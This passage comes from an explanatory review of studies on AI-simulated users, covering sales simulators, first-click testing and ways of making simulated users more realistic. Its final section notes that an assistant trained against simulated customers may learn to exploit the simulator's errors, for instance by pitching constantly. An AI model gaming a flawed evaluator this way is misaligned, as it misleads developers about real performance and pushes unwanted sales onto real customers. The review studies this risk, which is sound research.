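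Chen concludes that telling the simulator it may lose interest does not solve the problem, because the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. But even a perfect simulator would show this gap. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half of customers say they are busy and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time. If the replies score 0 and 3, it would average 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers.

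The instructed simulator has this pattern of errors in opposite directions. Chen's sample contained about as many buyers as non-buyers, but buyers made up only 28% of the full data. Weighted by the real proportions, the average bias is +0.31 for the ordinary Claude simulator and only +0.02 for the instructed one. An average near zero doesn't prove that the simulator is right, but the instruction may have worked much better than Chen suggests. Chen argues that the model had the same information as the customer and lacked only the ability to disengage, but a real customer also knows their own budget, mood and doubts.

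Chen's results on sales tactics don't depend on this comparison. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who trained a sales agent with these simulated customers would reward pitching more than real customers' responses justify.

Chen tested only one message at a time, so the study doesn't show whether a simulated customer who loses interest would stay uninterested. As one remedy, Chen suggests using a separate model of willingness to control how cooperative the simulator is. Before each conversation, developers could then set a realistic chance that the simulated customer will leave.

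### Where would a simulated user click?

Designers use a simpler test, first-click testing, to find out whether people understand a web page. Participants see a picture of the page and a task, such as buying a ticket, and click where they would start. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 repeat 12 such studies from real design projects, with 3,431 human participants and 45 tasks. The models chose from a list of places to click because they were bad at giving exact positions.

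GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but its distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. People clicked on nine different places per task on average, while the model clicked on about five, with most of its clicks usually on one. That is a serious weakness in a test meant to find confusing designs. If 60% of people click the correct menu and 25% click a misleading banner, a simulation that sends nearly everyone to the menu would hide the problem with the banner.

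These results came from asking the model to predict the clicks of a whole group at once. When Kuric and colleagues had it play participants one by one, with a different persona each time, nearly all the simulated participants clicked on the same place, and the distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96% of tasks. Neither detailed information about the participants nor GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning made a significant difference to the group predictions. All three researchers work at UXtweak, a company whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They see more promise in using models to try out a study before recruiting anyone, for example to find questions that people may not understand.

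### Making simulators more realistic

More detailed prompts can make a simulator less accurate. Zhou and colleagues prompted a GPT-5 Mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. It became less polite, and so more like real people, but it also expressed too much uncertainty. On the 50 tasks they tried, the average gap between the assistant's success with people and with the simulator grew from 18 to 29 points. More capable models were not consistently better simulators, although newer GPT models tended to be more realistic.

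Human conversations seem more useful, at least when they come from the same kind of task. They improved Google's simulated shoppers, but the four models trained for other kinds of imitation did badly on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) added a second set of conversations to ConvApparel, collected in the same way as the first.

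Another approach is to describe each user better. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, start with a real conversation between a person and an assistant. One model describes what the person wanted and how they behaved, and a second uses the description to act out the conversation again. A third compares the two versions and identifies what the description missed, and the first model then revises it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the similarity between the simulated and real users' behaviour rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one revision and to 6.1 after ten.

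Mehri and colleagues then trained a small model to write the improved descriptions directly. In tests on 700 conversations, its descriptions produced more faithful simulations than those by GPT-5.5. They also helped with new tasks, so they did more than store details of the original conversation. But a language model gave the similarity scores, and two of the seven sets of conversations were themselves simulated. A higher score also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will succeed as often with the simulator as it does with people.

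### Which errors matter for which use

Simulated customers can help developers find faults in an AI assistant even if they are far too polite to be realistic. If the assistant cancels the wrong order, the fault is real whether a person or a simulation made the request. But an assistant that passes these tests may still fail with vague or impatient customers, so developers still need to test it with them.

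If a simulator raises the success rates of two versions of an assistant by 14 points each, the better version still scores higher. The comparison fails if the simulator helps one version more, for example because that version depends on customers giving all their details at once. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one assistant, so they don't show how often simulated customers lead to the wrong ranking. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many assistants, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

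A company that wants to know how many customers its assistant will satisfy needs an accurate success rate, so even a constant bias matters. It could correct the simulated rate with a smaller human sample, much as researchers can correct simulated survey answers. If the assistant sells or persuades, that sample has to include people who are free to refuse.

Training is probably the riskiest use of simulated customers, because it changes the assistant in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Thousands of overenthusiastic replies to sales pitches could teach an assistant to pitch constantly, though an occasional one would do little harm in a search for software faults. Meshi and Goldman say researchers don't yet know how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant. They propose training assistants with simulated customers and measuring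 how well those assistants do with real customers.
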